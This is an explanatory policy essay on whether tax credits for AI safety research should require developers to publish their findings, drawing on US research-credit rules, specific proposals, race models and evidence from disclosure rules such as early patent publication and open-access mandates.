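# Should tax credits for AI safety research require publication of the results?

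## The credit, the publication requirement and the argument for it

A tax credit for AI safety research would reduce an AI developer's tax bill by a fixed percentage of what the developer spends on making its systems reliable, secure and controllable. Many governments already subsidize research in general this way. In 2025 an American advocacy group and two law professors each proposed a version for AI safety. The advocacy group's version would require developers that claim the credit to publish their findings.

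The usual argument for that condition is that the public subsidises research because people other than the researcher benefit from it, and they benefit more when they can read the results. But rivals and people who want to misuse AI systems can read the results too. If publishing costs a developer more than the credit is worth, the developer will not claim the credit, and the public will get neither the extra research nor the papers.

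### The ordinary research credit

Both proposals build on the research credit in section 41 of the US Internal Revenue Code. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). The credit is now among the largest tax subsidies for business, and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects it to reduce federal revenue by $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

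A tax credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size. A deduction lowers a company's taxable income, so at the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves $21. A $100 credit is subtracted from the tax itself and saves the full $100.

The credit is calculated from qualifying spending, which is mainly researchers' wages, supplies and part of what the company pays outside contractors. Equipment and buildings generally do not count, which matters to AI developers that buy their own computing hardware. The company chooses between two formulas. The regular credit is 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, which depends on how much the company spent on research in the past relative to its sales. The base cannot be less than half of current qualifying spending, and nearly all companies are at that minimum, so their credit is about 10% of qualifying spending. The alternative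 simplified credit is 14% of qualifying spending above half the company's average for the previous three years.

Under the simplified formula, a dollar of research earns 14 cents of credit this year but reduces later credits by 7 cents, leaving a net 7 cents. The dollar adds a third of a dollar to the three-year average, and therefore a sixth of a dollar to the base, in each of the next three years, which lowers the credit by about 2.3 cents each time. Because these reductions come later, the effective rate is slightly higher than 7%, at about 8%. The Congressional Research Service estimates an average of 8.2% across both formulas.

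Congress used base amounts so that the credit would pay only for additional research, and not give companies a windfall for research they would have done anyway. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit on all research would be.

A company with a large tax bill can generally use the credit and other business credits to cancel about three-quarters of the bill. It can carry any unused credit back one year or forward up to twenty. The credit is not refundable, so the government pays no cash when it exceeds the tax owed, although small start-ups may use up to $500,000 a year against payroll tax. A large developer that makes losses therefore gets no money now but can use the credit to reduce its future tax bills.

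Companies claim the credit on Form 6765, which they attach to their annual tax return, and keep records in case the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits them. Section 41 does not require them to publish their results. Section 6103 of the same code makes tax returns and the information in them confidential, with listed exceptions, so the public sees little beyond totals, which come out late. In February 2026, the most recent IRS figures on claims that the Congressional Research Service could cite were for 2014, when companies claimed $12.6 billion.

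This secrecy would make a publication condition harder to check, because outside researchers cannot learn which developers claimed the credit, or for which projects, and so cannot tell when a paper is missing. Congress would have to either require claimants to identify themselves or leave all the checking to the tax authority.

### A credit with a publication condition

In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (March 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish the findings, and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The credit would expire after ten years,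 so Congress would have to review it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's main example is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of very capable AI systems, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. The group takes this as a sign that commercial pressure crowds out safety work, and hopes that lowering the net cost of safety research would counter that pressure.

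A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Haykel writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanatory post, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had working public frameworks, so they would have to do little more than add some content to meet that condition. A wide range of research would qualify, including alignment (getting a system to act on human values and intentions), defences against attack, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI systems. Any software company might do some of this work to keep its customers.

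Haykel gives two reasons for requiring publication. It benefits the wider AI community, and it lets third parties judge whether the credit is paying for meaningful research. The second reason would hold even if no other developer used the results. Both the memo and the post allow for security considerations and redaction. Haykel leaves the implementing authorities to set the standard for an acceptable publication and to decide who would approve a redaction.

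Haykel's worked example is a fictional developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying spending. A true credit for a quarter of that spending, $10 million, would cut Matrix's tax from $210 million to $200 million at a 21% rate. But Haykel describes the $10 million as a tax-exempt portion of income. Matrix would then owe $207.9 million on $990 million of taxable income, a saving of $2.1 million. That is 5.25% of its safety spending, a lower rate than the ordinary credit gives on average.

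The wording is probably imprecise, since both documents call the incentive a 25% tax credit and Haykel offers the exemption only as one example of how it might work. Still, a developer will weigh the sum at stake against its disclosure loss, the profit it gives up because rivals can read its results. A developer that would publish for $10 million might well refuse to for $2.1 million.

The example also shows that the group would apply the 25% to all of the $40 million, not just to the increase over the previous year, so the rule about higher spending works as a threshold. If Matrix had spent $39.9 million the year before, an extra $100,000 would earn it a $10 million credit, nearly all of it windfall. If it had spent $40.1 million, it would get nothing. A developer would also have to raise its spending every year to keep the credit, which gives it a reason to grow the budget slowly.

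The table compares the tax saved under several designs for a company that spends $40 million this year and spent $30 million in each of the previous three years. One design, suggested in the LessWrong forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety*, would let companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs.

| Design | Calculation | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regular credit, at the minimum base | 20% of ($40m − $20m) | $4.0m |
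| Ordinary simplified credit | 14% of ($40m − $15m) | $3.5m |
| 25% credit on all spending | 25% of $40m | $10.0m |
| The same $10m as exempt income | 21% of $10m | $2.1m |
| 25% credit on the increase only | 25% of ($40m − $30m) | $2.5m |
| Extra 50% deduction | 21% of $20m | $4.2m |

These figures don't account for a rule that applies to the ordinary credit, under which a company must either reduce its deduction for research costs by the amount of the credit or accept a credit 21% smaller. If Congress applied that rule here, the $10 million would shrink to $7.9 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation intends its credit to complement existing research incentives but doesn't specify whether the same dollar of spending could earn both credits.

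Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers running at a loss. Otherwise, the credit would give a company that owes no tax little incentive to publish, because the reward would be years away.

### The credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose

The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama make the fuller academic case for a safety credit in *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026). They argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The companies collect the rewards of powerful systems, while society bears the gravest risks. *Racing to Safety* proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety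 work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also listed escalating tax penalties as a separate element.

The proposal's model is the tax credit for orphan drugs, medicines for diseases too rare to repay the cost of research. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) points out that drug companies did not lack money before Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983. The credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and he expects a safety credit to do the same at a well-funded AI company.

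The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, reports that it ties the credit to verifiable safety expenditure. The categories include staff training in secure design, alignment research, testing against attacks, and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). The draft would begin with broad categories and refine them as the field matures. According to Narotzki, it also provides for recapture, meaning the government would take back a tax benefit the company had already claimed if its AI systems had a significant safety failure. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, the IRS would also require detailed safety documentation.

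Arbel thinks the most serious objection to such subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell from ordinary capability research, and he refers readers to attestation and audit mechanisms in the article. He also argues that no company would build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability work. That may be true, but a company could relabel work it already planned to do, which takes little effort and is much harder to detect than diverting the money.

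In his essay, Arbel does not make publication a condition of the credit. But he also proposes a presidential medal for safety research, whose winners would have to publish certain safety practices or tools. The essay only outlines the credit, so it is weak evidence of what the full scheme would require.

### Where the proposals stand

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted its credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which could pass the Senate by simple majority. Axios reported on 6 March 2025 that the group would start pressing Republicans that week, and judged that they would be more receptive to financial incentives than to new regulation. Congress passed the bill that summer. It restored the immediate deduction of research costs, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no safety credit in its account of what the law did for research.

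As of October 2026, no known bill in Congress would create a tax credit for AI safety research. The closest measures concern training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), which two members introduced in February, would create a credit for training workers in AI. The 21 April text of a long omnibus AI bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) contains a tax credit for employees' cybersecurity education. However, the usual lists of bills may omit a relevant one. The law firm Steptoe warns that its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers only selected topics, and the tracker does not cover state or foreign legislatures.

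### Five premises

A condition of this kind could require publishing, restricted sharing or filing with an agency. Publishing means making the findings available to anyone. Restricted sharing means giving them only to named or vetted recipients, such as a government institute or other developers. Filing means giving them to a government body, which may keep them confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for publishing, with exceptions. The safety documentation in the Eyal-Cohen and Arbel scheme looks closer to filing, which can help an auditor, but other researchers learn nothing from it.

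The argument for requiring publication rests on five premises:

1. Safety research benefits people who do not pay for it.
2. Publication enlarges that benefit.
3. Developers will accept the condition and not forgo the credit.
4. The good done by publication exceeds the harm.
5. A tax authority can tell real compliance from pretence.

The first premise alone supports a credit but not a publication condition. That premise is also the standard justification for the section 41 credit, which companies receive whether or not they publish. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that research typically returns two to four times as much to society as to the company that does it, and those returns arise under a credit that doesn't require disclosure.

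AI safety research can benefit people who don't pay for it in two ways. If it makes a model less likely to cause an accident, the people who would have been harmed are better off without needing to read a paper. If it teaches other developers how to make their own models safer, they gain from the findings without paying for them, which is called a knowledge spillover. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base their case mainly on the harms that companies impose on everyone else. That case would hold even if every result stayed secret, so the argument for requiring publication has to rest on knowledge spillovers.

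The argument also depends on the requirement leading developers to publish results they would otherwise have withheld. They already publish some of their safety research, and paying them for papers they would have published anyway adds nothing.

Arbel describes a problem of appropriability, in which a company that shares a safety breakthrough bears the cost of finding it and its competitors use it for free. Where safety helps to sell a product, sharing also gives away an advantage. The second and third premises are therefore in tension, because the findings that would help other developers most may also be the ones that cost their owner most to disclose. As a counterexample, Arbel cites Volvo, which opened its three-point seat belt design to other carmakers in 1959 and built a reputation on safety. Whether AI developers are in a similar position is an empirical question, and the answer depends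 partly on the size of the credit. Matrix would publish for $10 million only if it expected to lose less than that by doing so.

The third premise concerned the developer's profits, and the fourth concerns harm to the public. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards can help both the engineers who repair them and the people who want to get past them. The advocacy group's answer is to allow redaction, but each passage that a developer removes for security also removes something another researcher might have learned. A generous redaction rule would therefore make the third and fourth premises easier to satisfy and the second harder.

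The fifth premise gives the tax authority an unfamiliar job. An IRS examiner can compare a wage bill with a payroll record, but would need knowledge of the field to judge whether a paper contains a project's real findings or only the part that no rival could use. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI. Unless someone other than the developer can find out what was left out, the developer can collect the full credit for a paper that omits the useful part.

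## Who else gains from safety research, and what that implies for a subsidy

Safety research reduces harm to the public and gives other developers knowledge. Both benefits are reasons to subsidise it, but only the second depends on publication. The size of each benefit therefore determines how much support the research deserves and on what terms.

### Benefits that don't require publication

*Tax Policy for Innovation* (Hall, 2022) gives two reasons why companies do too little research that serves a public good. Other companies can copy the findings, as they can with any research. The findings also help produce something, such as cleaner air, that companies have little reason to supply because people can enjoy it without paying. Economists call this a double externality and usually discuss it in connection with environmental research. A subsidy can make up for both problems, but requiring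 publication worsens the first by making the findings easier to copy.

Some of the benefit goes to a developer's own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Extra safety training by the supplier lowers those costs for every agency. The supplier can charge more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the fee with each agency and doesn't keep the whole gain, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole. The agencies benefit by using the safer model, without needing to see the method. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this one and leaves out catastrophes.

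For catastrophes, the benefit could be far larger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Even a small reduction in the risk could justify a large subsidy, but using this reasoning to defend a publication condition also requires showing that publishing lowers the risk further.

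### How economists estimate spillovers

The best evidence on spillovers comes from ordinary corporate research. It is hard to interpret because other companies can learn from one company's research but can also lose customers to the better product it leads to, which economists call business stealing. If business stealing were the larger effect, companies might already be doing too much research, and a subsidy would make things worse.

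In 2013 Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen introduced a way to separate the two effects, using data on 705 companies up to 2001. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applied it to 1,985 American companies with data up to 2015. The method measures how close two companies are in technology, based on whether their patents fall into the same classes, and how close they are in the market, based on whether they sell in the same industries. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phone batteries may patent similar inventions but sell to different customers, so each should gain from the other's research and lose little to it. For each company, the economists added up the research of all the others twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in the market. They then looked at how the company fared as each total grew.

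Both studies found learning and business stealing, and the learning effect was larger in both. In the later study, a company's market value relative to its physical capital was about 3% higher when technologically similar companies did 10% more research, and a little under 1% lower when its market competitors did 10% more. Research by technologically similar companies was also associated with higher productivity, while research by market competitors had no clear effect on it.

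These patterns could have other causes. For example, growing demand could lead all the companies in a field to do more research and also make them more valuable. To check, the economists used differences in state and federal research tax credits, which change how much research companies do for reasons unrelated to demand. The effect on productivity remained. The estimated effect of technologically similar research on market value fell by about two-thirds, so the existence of spillovers is better established than their size.

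Lucking and his co-authors estimate that an extra dollar of research brings society a return of 58% and the company that pays for it a return of 14%, a ratio of about four to one. In an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they reported that the ratio had risen from three to four. These figures are in the upper half of the range that the Congressional Research Service cites.

Applying the four-to-one ratio to AI safety would be a mistake. The method relies on patents, and the patent data end in 2006. Safety findings are often papers, code or changes in how a company trains its models, which patents may miss. The studies also measure benefits through companies' market value, patents, productivity and research spending, so they leave out the benefit to bystanders when an accident is prevented. But if a rival used a safety finding to sell a more powerful and more dangerous model,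 its higher sales would count as a positive spillover.

The estimates are even less useful for judging the publication condition. The companies in the data could keep findings secret, and we can't tell from a single average return how much more others would have gained if every result had been published. Studies of rules that forced companies to disclose come closer to measuring this.

Averages also don't show which projects a credit would pay for. Hall points out that a tax credit lets the company choose its projects, and that the company ranks them by its own return, while society might rank them differently. Her example is the "me-too" drug, which differs slightly from an existing medicine and takes a large share of the market but does little more for patients. An AI developer might likewise prefer safety work that protects its own product's reputation to work that any developer could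 use. Economists expect basic research to produce larger spillovers than applied research, but a single-rate credit rewards both equally.

### A $10 million example

No one has measured the spillovers from AI safety research, so a made-up example shows most clearly how publication affects a subsidy. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million. It is worth $7 million to the developer if the results stay secret, and it spares the public $2 million of harm. Other developers could gain up to $6 million if they learned everything the project found.

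Some findings leak even without publication, because staff change jobs and rivals study each other's products. Suppose that other developers get 30% of the project's potential value to them if the developer publishes nothing, and 90% if it publishes. Suppose also that publication lowers the project's value to the developer to $5.5 million, a disclosure loss of $1.5 million.

| $ millions | Secret | Published |
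|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Harm spared to the public | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value to other developers | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| **Social value** | **10.8** | **12.9** |
| Social value minus the $10m cost | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Subsidy the developer needs to break even | 3.0 (30%) | 4.5 (45%) |

The project is worth doing whether or not the results are published, but the developer won't do it without a subsidy. Publication raises the social value by $2.1 million, because other developers gain an extra $3.6 million and the project's developer loses $1.5 million. It also raises the subsidy the developer needs from 30% to 45% of the cost.

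A publication condition with too low a rate can therefore do harm. At a rate of 35%, a credit without the condition would make the secret project worthwhile for the developer, and society would be $0.8 million better off. If Congress added the condition and kept the rate at 35%, the developer would lose money on the project and wouldn't start it. The 25% rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would be too low for this project with or without publication. If publishing cost the developer more than $3.6 million, secrecy with a 30% subsidy would be better for society than publication, however large the subsidy for publishing.

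When customers move from one company to another, it is easy to count the same profit twice. The $5.4 million in the table is everything other developers gain, including profit from any customers they win from the developer that did the research. If that developer's whole $1.5 million loss is profit that went to rivals, it is already part of the $5.4 million. Moving profit between companies doesn't make society richer, so the table lowers the developer's value from $7 million to $5.5 million. Someone who left it at $7 million, or who added the captured profit to the rivals' gain a second time, would get a social value of $14.4 million and overstate the benefit of publishing.

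The subsidy also doesn't need to equal other people's whole gain. In the published case they gain $7.4 million, but $4.5 million is enough to get the project done. Hall warns that economists measure the gap between society's return and the company's at the amount of research the company does now. To set a subsidy, a government needs to know the gap at the larger amount it is aiming for, where both returns are probably lower and the gap may be different. So even a reliable four-to-one ratio for safety research would not be enough to set the right rate for a credit.

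### How a subsidy could speed up a race

Both columns of the table show $2 million of harm avoided, which assumes that no one changes how much risk they take. But developers might use the money from a credit, or the methods published under a publication condition, to build more powerful systems sooner. Economists have studied this possibility with models of companies racing to develop advanced AI.

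Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. For a developer that puts X<sub>p</sub> of computing power into performance and X<sub>s</sub> into safety:

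- performance: p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>
- safety: s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The important term is θ, which sets how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful.

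If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety odds change by a factor of 2<sup>α−θβ</sup>. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, that chance rises to about 91% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, it falls to about 86%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

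A safety credit is different, because it is meant to lower the price of safety work alone. It would have the same effect as cheaper computing power only if developers could also claim it for performance work by labeling that work as safety. The definition of qualifying spending therefore matters for safety as well as for the budget.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a small subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster more likely, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. These findings come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from mathematical proofs. A non-refundable credit would be an unequal subsidy of this kind, because profitable developers would get the money at once and loss-making ones would have to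 wait. It would also be far too small to force any developer out of the race.

Extra money can also matter when the price of safety work stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hurts every firm.

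In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can put some of the extra resources into safety, and the danger may fall, according to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Firms then race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

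A windfall from a safety credit would give a developer extra resources of exactly this kind, and the developer could spend them on speed.

### When sharing safety findings still helps

Neither of those models includes published safety findings. Robert Trager and four co-authors built one that does, and Modeling Cooperation, which made an online tool for exploring it, describes the results. If researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company, each company can offer the same performance at less risk, or better performance at the same risk. Competition pushes companies towards better performance, and in the model this can cancel the whole improvement in safety.

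Economists call this risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets also lead people to take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the protection. Companies in a race may react more strongly, because each fears that its rivals will use the new method to get ahead.

Shared findings still reduce risk in the model if companies are already building systems about as powerful as they can. Such a company can't easily turn a safer method into better performance, so its systems become safer. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit. A company that has limited its systems' power for safety can respond to a small safety improvement by making them more powerful, and only a large improvement is sure to leave everyone safer. A shared finding can raise total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice.

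Published results reach careless developers as well as careful ones, which is a point in favour of publication. But the careless ones would still have to use the published methods, and they are more likely to do so if the methods are cheap and don't make their products worse.

Because of risk compensation, other developers in the $10 million example could gain the full $5.4 million by using a published safety method to make better products, while the public ended up no safer than if the method had stayed secret. Publication would still be worthwhile, since the table doesn't count any extra safety from it. It would stop being worthwhile if the other developers' reaction caused more than $2.1 million of additional harm.

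What developers publish also affects how hard they race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common limit on their research. If every company immediately published what it learned about making systems more powerful, they would go as slowly as under the common limit, because no company could get ahead. A publication condition on safety research would still let companies keep those capability findings secret, so they would still have a reason to race.

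Safety work still lowers the danger in Gan's model. Requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The common limit would reduce it to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and does not offer it as a forecast, so the comparison between the policies is more informative than the percentages.

Sharing can also slow a race when it is part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leading competitor can sometimes reduce the danger by giving a weaker one some of its technical discoveries in return for a promise not to pursue the risky technology. The leader has to offer something the other side wants and can't get elsewhere, so it can't bargain with a discovery it has already published to claim a tax credit.

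## What forced disclosure has done to later research

The $10 million example assumed that publication would triple what other developers gain from a safety project. No known study measures what happens when a tax credit requires publication. The closest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a new rule or agreement opened or closed access to some research but left similar research alone. Economists can then compare the two groups before and after the change.

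### Earlier publication of patent applications

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor has to describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Until 2000, the US patent office published the description only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. If the office rejected an application or the inventor withdrew it, the description was never published.

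The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 requires the US patent office to publish most patent applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) measures the rule's effect by matching each of 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with its "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had always published at 18 months. A boom in some technology should have raised citations to both twins, so a rise for the US twin alone suggests that the new rule was the cause.

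Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on, and economists use those citations as a rough sign that someone learned from an invention. After the change, the number of citations the US patents received over ten years rose by 14.7% relative to their twins. The first few citations also arrived 25% to 29% sooner. Companies' citations to their own patents did not consistently rise, which fits the explanation that outsiders were learning from the disclosures.

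Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. The most similar inventions became about 2% less alike, while more distantly related ones became more alike, which suggests that inventors avoided each other's exact projects and borrowed more ideas from less related work. The 2% drop is less certain, because it disappeared when Hegde and colleagues measured similarity by the patents' text instead of their technical categories. Less duplication would be valuable in AI safety too, where two developers may each spend months finding out that the same method fails.

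The study's main weakness is that the inventions were not secret before the law changed. Anyone could read the matching European application 18 months after filing, so the study measures only the effect of publishing in the United States as well. Hegde and colleagues argue that inventors mostly search their own country's patents. They support this by finding a larger effect for inventions whose matching application was in Japanese, and very little effect for those that an international treaty had already put into one searchable collection. Revealing a real secret might therefore have a larger effect than the 14.7% the study found.

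The law also let applicants keep a US application secret until the patent office granted it, provided they gave up foreign patents. About 9% of applicants did so, and in one class of electrical inventions a quarter did. Those inventions have no European counterpart, so the comparison leaves out the applicants who were willing to give up the most for secrecy. Citations rose more in fields where more applicants opted out, which is some evidence that the most useful findings are also the ones inventors lose the most by disclosing.

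### Free access to published papers

In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the medical research in the United States, began requiring the scientists it supports to make their papers free to read online. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) found that free access to those papers rose by 50 percentage points. After 2008, patents also cited NIH-funded papers in their text 12% to 27% more often. Patent citations to papers without NIH funding didn't change, and neither did those to funded papers in journals that the rule didn't affect.

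An earlier draft put the increase at 25% to 51%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development*, which studies a similar rule at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, reports patent results similar to Bryan and Ozcan's. *The economic impact of open science*, a review of the field, found very few studies with robust numbers on how open access affects innovation.

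Academic scientists did not cite the newly free papers more often. Staudt (2019), in *Mandating Access*, examined about a million NIH papers and got noisy estimates that changed with the method. The journal version, *Mandating Access* (2020), suggests that most researchers could already read the medical literature, so the rule gave them little new access. The rule instead benefited inventors who had lacked easy access.

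The NIH rule applied to papers that were already in journals, where a company could have bought a copy. The result therefore shows the effect of cheaper access, and AI developers usually post their safety papers for free already. A publication condition would matter for findings that would otherwise stay unpublished, and the NIH study has no data on those.

### Mice, genes and wartime inventions

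Access can also mean permission to use something. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research, and it put conditions on academics who wanted to use or share the animals. The NIH negotiated agreements in 1998 and 1999 that removed most of those conditions for academic work. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Research using the covered mice increased, and much of the increase came from scientists who were new to them and from new lines of inquiry.

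The papers describing these mice were already public, so the agreements changed only who could work with the animals and on what terms. The study also measures academic papers, so it provides little evidence of how companies respond.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) studies a case in which a company controlled data. Around 2001, the private firm Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. The public project put its results in the public domain. Celera let academics see its data but limited how they could share it, and it charged companies for access. Its control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, which happened within about two years.

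Williams compared Celera's genes with those that had been public from the start. Celera's temporary control reduced later scientific work and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20% to 30%, and the gap persisted after the genes became free to use. Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, which Williams tried to rule out by following the same genes as they moved into the public domain. The study is also more useful than most because it covers diagnostic tests, which doctors can use, and not just citations.

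During the Second World War, the US government imposed secrecy instead, issuing secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. An order stopped the patent office from granting the patent and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Gross (2019) found that the orders reduced later invention that built on the hidden work and held back the work's commercial use. The orders also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended.

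These orders come closest to the secrecy that a publication condition would end, because outsiders could not read the work anywhere. But an inventor under an order also had no patent and could not freely sell the invention, and either restriction alone could have held back later work. The government chose the inventions for their military importance, so it is hard to find comparable ordinary patents.

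### Do companies do less research when they have to disclose it?

Most of these studies follow what happened to research that already existed. A publication condition could also lead developers to do more or less research.

The best evidence comes from the patent law of 1999, which brought publication forward by years in fields where the patent office had been slow but changed little in faster fields. Hegde and colleagues compared American listed companies from 1998 to 2003 according to how slow their fields had been. After the law, about 16 months of earlier publication, the typical difference between companies, was associated with about 4% more research spending. The economists calculate that raising a 20% research tax credit to at least 26% would have had a similar effect.

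That is the opposite of what the Nobel laureates feared, but it is the net result of two opposing effects, which Valentine (2019) describes in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* Disclosure reveals a company's secrets to its competitors and shortens its lead. It also lets the company learn from their disclosures, which can make its own research less uncertain and more efficient. The 4% suggests that the average listed company in the sample gained more by learning from others than it lost by disclosing. When Hegde and colleagues measured research as a share of sales, the result depended more on which companies they included.

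A publication condition on a tax credit would distribute these effects differently from the patent law. That law applied to nearly everyone, so a company that had to disclose more could also read more of what others disclosed. Only developers that claim the credit would have to publish, so a rival that doesn't claim it could read their findings and keep its own secret. If only one developer claimed the credit, it would bear the whole loss from disclosure and learn nothing from the others. The more developers claimed it, the more the effects would resemble those of the patent law.

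Patent applicants also had legal protection that people who publish safety research usually lack. Once the office granted a patent, its owner could stop others from using the invention. The 1999 law also let owners collect royalties for use between publication and grant. A developer that publishes an unpatented training method can't charge a rival that copies it. Patent applicants who found publication too harmful could also opt out, so the increase in research happened under a rule that exempted some of the companies most reluctant to publish.

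Murray and colleagues also found that easier access to the mice did not discourage scientists from engineering new ones. However, academics advance their careers when others use their work, so they have less to lose from openness than a company does.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), a later version of his study, Gross finds that companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders banned disclosure rather than requiring it, but the companies responded to an unwelcome rule by changing what they worked on. An AI developer could respond to a publication condition by shifting its safety research towards topics it doesn't mind publishing. A study that looked only at spending could miss this change, because the total might not fall.

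### State research credits and the flow of information

Many American states offer research tax credits in addition to the federal one, and they introduced them in different years. Hu (2023), in *Information Transparency and the Effectiveness of R&D Tax Credits*, a doctoral dissertation in accounting, examines whether these credits led to more patents in places where information flowed more freely. Hu uses two indirect measures of openness and does not compare credits that required publication with credits that did not.

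In states that adopt a legal rule called the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably reveal the old employer's trade secrets. Information then spreads less, because people carry much of it with them when they change jobs. Hu's estimates imply that a credit was associated with about 11% more patents three years later in states without the doctrine, and about 9% fewer in states with it.

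This seems to support the idea that credits work better where companies can learn from each other, but two other results in the same analysis count against it. Without a credit, the doctrine was associated with about 23% more patents, so protecting secrets did not seem to hurt innovation overall. And for unlisted companies, the doctrine strengthened the credit's effect. Hu attributes this to unlisted companies being able to keep their staff and ideas, while listed companies found it harder to hire people away from them. The doctrine restricts workers as well as information, and the data can't separate the two effects.

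Hu's other measure is the share of listed companies in the industries that make up a state's economy. Listed companies must publish accounts and other reports, so an industry with many of them has more public information. The table gives Hu's estimates, converted into percentages, of the change in each outcome associated with a credit in the most and least transparent thirds of the sample.

| Outcome three years later | Most transparent | Least transparent | Is the gap statistically significant? |
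|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +11% | +8% | No |
| Citations to those patents | +27% | +6% | Yes |
| Highly cited patents | +17% | +20% | No |

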